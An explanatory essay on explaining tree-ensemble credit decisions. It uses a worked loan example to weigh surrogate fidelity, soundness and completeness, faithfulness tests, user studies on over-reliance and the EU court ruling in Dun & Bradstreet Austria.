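A lender using a forest cannot show the applicant a single marked branch. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) groups similar trees and summarises each group's features and rules. It counts two trees as identical if they contain the same rules in a different order, which avoids some arbitrary differences between equivalent trees. But the display is designed for researchers who use forests in their own work, and an applicant would still have to combine several groups of trees to understand one vote. The lender can keep the two sentences unchanged, as long as a program has proved that the low income is sufficient for a refusal and has run the counterfactual through the forest.

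## How much faithfulness is given up to make an explanation comprehensible?

A lender that finds its loan tree too long for a letter could shorten it to one rule that approves applicants with an income of at least 40,000 and refuses everyone else. The tree uses three yes-or-no facts, which have eight possible combinations, and the rule gives the same answer as the tree for seven of them. The exception is a high income with a missed payment and no guarantor, where the tree refuses but the rule approves, so applicants in this group who rely on the rule will wrongly expect a loan.

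The combination is also common. Of the lender's 100 past applicants, 30 had it, so the rule matches the tree for only 70. The table compares the rule with other short versions of the tree. The last column counts the applicants to whom each version would give a sufficient reason, meaning facts that guarantee the loan tree's decision.

| Short version | Questions | Matches among 8 combinations | Matches among 100 applicants | Applicants given a sufficient reason |
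|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| Approve if income is at least 40,000 | 1 | 7 | 70 | 20 |
| Approve if there is no missed payment | 1 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| Approve if income is at least 40,000 and there is no missed payment (income first) | 2 | 7 | 95 | 65 |
| The smaller loan tree | 3 | 8 | 100 | 100 |

The income rule is the better one-question version if every combination counts equally, but the missed-payment rule is better if every past applicant counts equally. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the lender also states which inputs it used to calculate the score.

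The missed-payment rule matches the tree's decision for 90 applicants, but the reason it gives isn't correct for any of them. The tree can approve an applicant with a missed payment if they have a guarantor, and it can refuse one with a clean record if their income is too low. The income rule has lower fidelity, but its reason is correct for the 20 applicants with a low income.

### How fidelity grows with size

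Three questions are enough to match the loan tree perfectly. A vote among many equal trees is harder to imitate. Suppose a forest has nine one-question trees, each of which checks for one warning sign, and refuses anyone with at least five signs. If the signs are independent and each is present half the time, the best imitation that checks only some of them goes with the majority of those it checks:

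| Signs the single tree may check | Leaves | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64% |
| 3 | 6 | 71% |
| 5 | 20 | 79% |
| 7 | 70 | 86% |
| 9 | 252 | 100% |

A tree with 20 leaves is larger than any in Piltaver and colleagues' survey, and it still gives the wrong answer for a fifth of applicants. But the rule fits in one sentence, so how much faithfulness the lender has to give up depends on the form of the explanation as well as the model.

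In published results for real models, the fidelity gained by making an explanation more complex also varies. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (2020) extracted rules at tree depths from one to five. Fidelity generally rose with depth on every data set, but on some it rose so little that an extremely simple explanation would do almost as well. In an example from *DeforestVis* (2023), a surrogate of three one-question trees reproduced over 97% of the original model's behaviour.

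A surrogate's faithfulness also depends on the program that builds it. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) plots the fidelity of its surrogate trees against their number of nodes. At every size, these trees were more faithful than CART trees and Breiman and Shang's born-again trees.

In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) replaced forests of 500 trees with one to ten representative trees. They grouped the forest's trees, then either picked the most typical tree from each group or built a new one from questions that occur in the forest. Fidelity generally rose with the number of representative trees. On real data, the picked trees usually matched the forest more closely, while the new trees had fewer leaves. Vidal and colleagues found that an exact single-tree copy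 can be larger than the forest itself.

All these curves measure whether two models give the same answers. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls this external fidelity and distinguishes it from internal fidelity, which is whether the models reach their answers in the same way. One test of internal fidelity compares how the two models rank features by importance.

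The two kinds of fidelity can favour different methods. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 methods on 67 data sets and in 11 simulations where they knew which features affected the outcome. No method was best at everything. On real classification data, inTrees did best overall. In the classification simulations, picking the forest's most typical tree was the method that stayed closest to the forest's use of features. Mairhöfer and colleagues conclude that similar predictions alone are not enough to explain a forest.

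### Approximating the whole or describing a part

According to the income rule, the tree refuses everyone with an income below 40,000 and approves everyone else. The first part is always true, but the second is false for 30 of the 80 past applicants with a high income. The lender could shorten the rule further by keeping only the first part, which covers just 20 of the 100 applicants.

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and complete to the extent that it describes all of the system ("the whole truth"). The full income rule gives up some soundness to cover every applicant, while the shortened one gives up completeness. Other authors use these terms differently. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning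 Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) define completeness as how accurately a description matches the model, which is closer to what Kulesza and colleagues call soundness.

The main kinds of explanation compare as follows:

| Explanation | Is it true of the model? | Which inputs does it cover? |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree, or an exact single-tree copy of a forest | yes | all |
| Global surrogate | not where the two models disagree | all |
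| Local surrogate such as LIME | approximately | those near the applicant |
| Anchors rule | for roughly a chosen share of cases, such as 95% | those that satisfy the rule |
| Shapley values | yes, for the chosen value function | very little beyond the applicant's own case |
| Path through a single tree | yes, but some conditions may be unnecessary | those that follow the same path |
| Sufficient reason | yes | those that share the stated values |
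| Counterfactual that the lender has checked | yes | the applicant's case and one alternative |

For the applicant who missed a payment, has a guarantor and earns 30,000, the sufficient reason is the low income, which determines the decision for four of the eight combinations. The counterfactual, a higher income with everything else unchanged, gives the decision for a fifth combination. A letter with both statements doesn't cover the other three, whereas the income rule covers all eight and gets one wrong. That error matters to this applicant, who might raise their income to 40,000 and drop the guarantor. A credit analyst who wants an overview of the lender's policy would learn little from the letter, though, and might prefer a surrogate with a known error rate.

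The lender can also combine sound explanations into a complete one by listing every minimal sufficient reason for approval and for refusal. The loan tree has only four such reasons, two for each decision, but a large forest may have far too many to list.

A sound explanation can still leave someone with a false belief. For example, an applicant who reads only about the low income might assume that 40,000 would always be enough. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues propose pairing explanations so that one counters the wrong inferences people might draw from the other, as the counterfactual does in the letter (*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, 2025).

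### Soundness and completeness in a music experiment

Kulesza and colleagues tested both properties with 17 people who had no background in computer science. To recommend songs, their program first chose artists that similar listeners had played, then used an ensemble of 100 decision trees to predict which of those artists' songs the participant would like. Participants listened to up to eight songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the program had picked each song.

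The researchers varied soundness in the explanation of the second stage. The soundest version showed a sample of trees from the ensemble, the middle version one surrogate tree, and the least sound version a surrogate with a single question. They varied completeness mainly by changing how much participants learned about the rest of the program, such as how many similar listeners it had used and how the two stages fitted together. They scored understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting the number of incorrect statements each person made from the number of correct ones and rescaling the result.

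| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | three of the four best scores for understanding |
| Medium | Medium | most scores near the bottom |
| High | Low | scores among the worst |
| Low | High | second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

Participants given the fullest version understood the program best and mostly found the effort worthwhile, although Kulesza and colleagues had expected that version to overwhelm people and the middle one to strike the best balance. The researchers conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, and they advise designers to reduce soundness first if users find a full explanation too much work.

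That advice is doubtful for loans. Each version had only four or five readers, and the experiment varied soundness in one part of the program and completeness mostly in another, so it did not compare them on equal terms. A false explanation of a song recommendation also does the listener very little harm, whereas a loan applicant who is misled about a refusal may spend months on the wrong change.

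The participants could not reliably tell soundness from completeness. On a 21-point scale, their ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points on average. Those who got the one-question surrogate rated it as slightly more sound than complete, although it was more complete than sound. Some did notice that something was wrong, and one couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up in the explanation.

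### Must an explanation of a black box be wrong?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong for some inputs. She uses "explanation" to mean a second model that imitates most of the black box's behaviour. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and someone who doesn't know which cases are wrong cannot trust it.

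Those cases can be hard to predict. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tested a program that decides which inputs a small tree can handle in place of an XGBoost model. Across 35 data sets, the program's median score for telling suitable inputs from unsuitable ones was between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A lender has an easier task because it can compare both models' answers for each application, but matching answers do not guarantee that the reason given is correct.

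Rudin considers mismatched reasons the more important problem. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. If so, a surrogate could predict the scores well from a feature that COMPAS never uses. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The term fits the missed-payment rule, which summarises quite well who gets a loan but doesn't explain any individual decision.

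Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to surrogates but not to explanations that are partial and exact. For example, the loan tree refuses everyone with an income below 40,000, and a program can prove similar statements about a forest. Such a statement can't replace the model because it doesn't cover every case, but it is still true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue similarly to Rudin in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an interpretation approximates the model and loses information, so it must deviate from the model's reasoning on some inputs. But an explanation can omit information without stating anything false.

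Rudin also objects that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense, and this objection does apply to partial explanations. She shows two heat maps of the parts of a photo that a neural network relied on. The map that supposedly explains why the animal is a husky looks almost the same as the one for why it is a flute. Exact explanations of large forests, by contrast, are often far too long, as Takemura and colleagues' majority explanations were for German credit. If the lender cannot find a reason that is both guaranteed and short, it again has to choose between a false explanation and an unreadable one.

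Rudin proposes using a readable model from the start. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal as a rule that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. Many lenders would struggle to prove that, because the accuracy gap between single trees and ensembles was small on most of the data sets compared earlier. Even a readable model leaves a choice of explanation, because the path through a single tree is faithful to the program's steps but may list conditions that did not matter. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it.

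### Why a convincing explanation is not evidence of a faithful one

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model made the prediction.

People's ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge that would not need the explanation. The ratings measure plausibility instead. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a question-answering system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights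 and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system works.

Researchers therefore need tests that don't depend on human opinion. For language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes such testing as an open problem, because nobody can observe the decision process directly and different tests can lead to different conclusions. Trees are easier to test because a program can follow every step and prove whether a stated reason guarantees the decision.

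Researchers still have to decide what an explanation should be faithful to. Under one test that Jacovi and Goldberg found in the literature, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. The original and smaller loan trees always make the same decisions, but their paths differ. The path therefore fails this test, although it records exactly what the program did, while the full set of minimal sufficient reasons passes. This makes the test more suitable for an applicant than for an auditor who has to check the program's steps.

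Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, rather than declare it faithful or unfaithful, and to measure this for particular groups of inputs or even single inputs. For the income rule, separate scores for low and high incomes would be more useful than an overall score of 70%.

### Do simpler explanations lead to better decisions?

People find small, clear models easier to predict, but this does not necessarily help them notice a model's mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight features, and participants either saw its formula or did not. Its predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation could affect the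 results.

Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who saw an eight-feature black box, even though most people would have done better on ordinary apartments by following the model.

The researchers also included unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected this price less than people who did not. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned among participants who got no warning but essentially disappeared among those told that the apartment was unusual. The researchers suspect that the formula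 distracted participants from the apartment itself.

The model was a linear regression, so a small decision tree might have different effects. The results still give a lender reason not to assume that employees will catch bad decisions just because they can read the tree. The lender could ask employees to assess an application before seeing the tree's output, or flag unusual applications for them.

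Short explanations of single decisions can also make advice more persuasive without making it more useful. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked people without diabetes to imagine they had it and had to choose insulin doses with a computer's advice. One group saw rules, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. Another saw two similar past situations, one with the same advice and one with different advice. A third saw no explanation.

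In the first experiment, with 45 people, the rules helped participants identify the factor that had decided the advice, but not predict the advice in new situations. Participants who saw rules felt they understood the system better than those who saw no explanations, but participants' perceived understanding did not correlate significantly with their performance on either test.

In the second experiment, with 45 new participants, the system's advice was right only two thirds of the time, and feedback during a practice round let people learn when it was wrong. Rules and examples both led people to follow the advice more often, but neither significantly increased correct decisions. The evidence is weaker for rules than for examples, because the result for rules was barely significant and depended on excluding one participant. The researchers also counted how often people followed the advice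 overall, not how often they followed wrong advice. Still, the rules accurately described how the system reached its advice, so even a faithful explanation can make people too ready to accept a bad decision.

Providing details in stages can avoid the choice between a short explanation and a detailed one. In the study *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, people who could open more detail at their own pace took in much more than those who read a summary, and reported similar mental effort. Showing all the details at once did not reliably make people better at criticising the system than showing a summary. Participants preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable, but according to the study, this does not mean a summary is adequate. The explanations were about a system's training data, so the result may not carry over to trees, but it supports sending a short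 letter with the full tree available on request.

### What European law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide how much detail a person can demand about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it weighted certain social and demographic data equally, and had sent her a score that suggested very good credit.

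An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the firm should disclose her data, the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The Court of Justice ruled that providing a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. So a lender could not meet its duty to explain a decision by printing every path an application takes through a forest of 500 trees.

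The explanation also has to be true. The court requires the firm to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of their data it used, however complex the calculation. This is meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. On this reading, even a clear surrogate would be hard to defend if it relied on different features from the real model.

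For credit scoring, the court suggests that it could be enough to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, but it leaves that decision in this case to the Austrian court. Such information is close to a counterfactual explanation, although the judgment neither uses the term nor requires the smallest possible change to the data.

A firm also cannot refuse to explain simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

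The lender's letter about the low income nearly meets these requirements. It gives a true reason and a change that would have led to approval, but it does not mention that the tree also uses payment records. The lender could fix this by adding one sentence: "Our system can use your income, your payment record and whether you have a guarantor."
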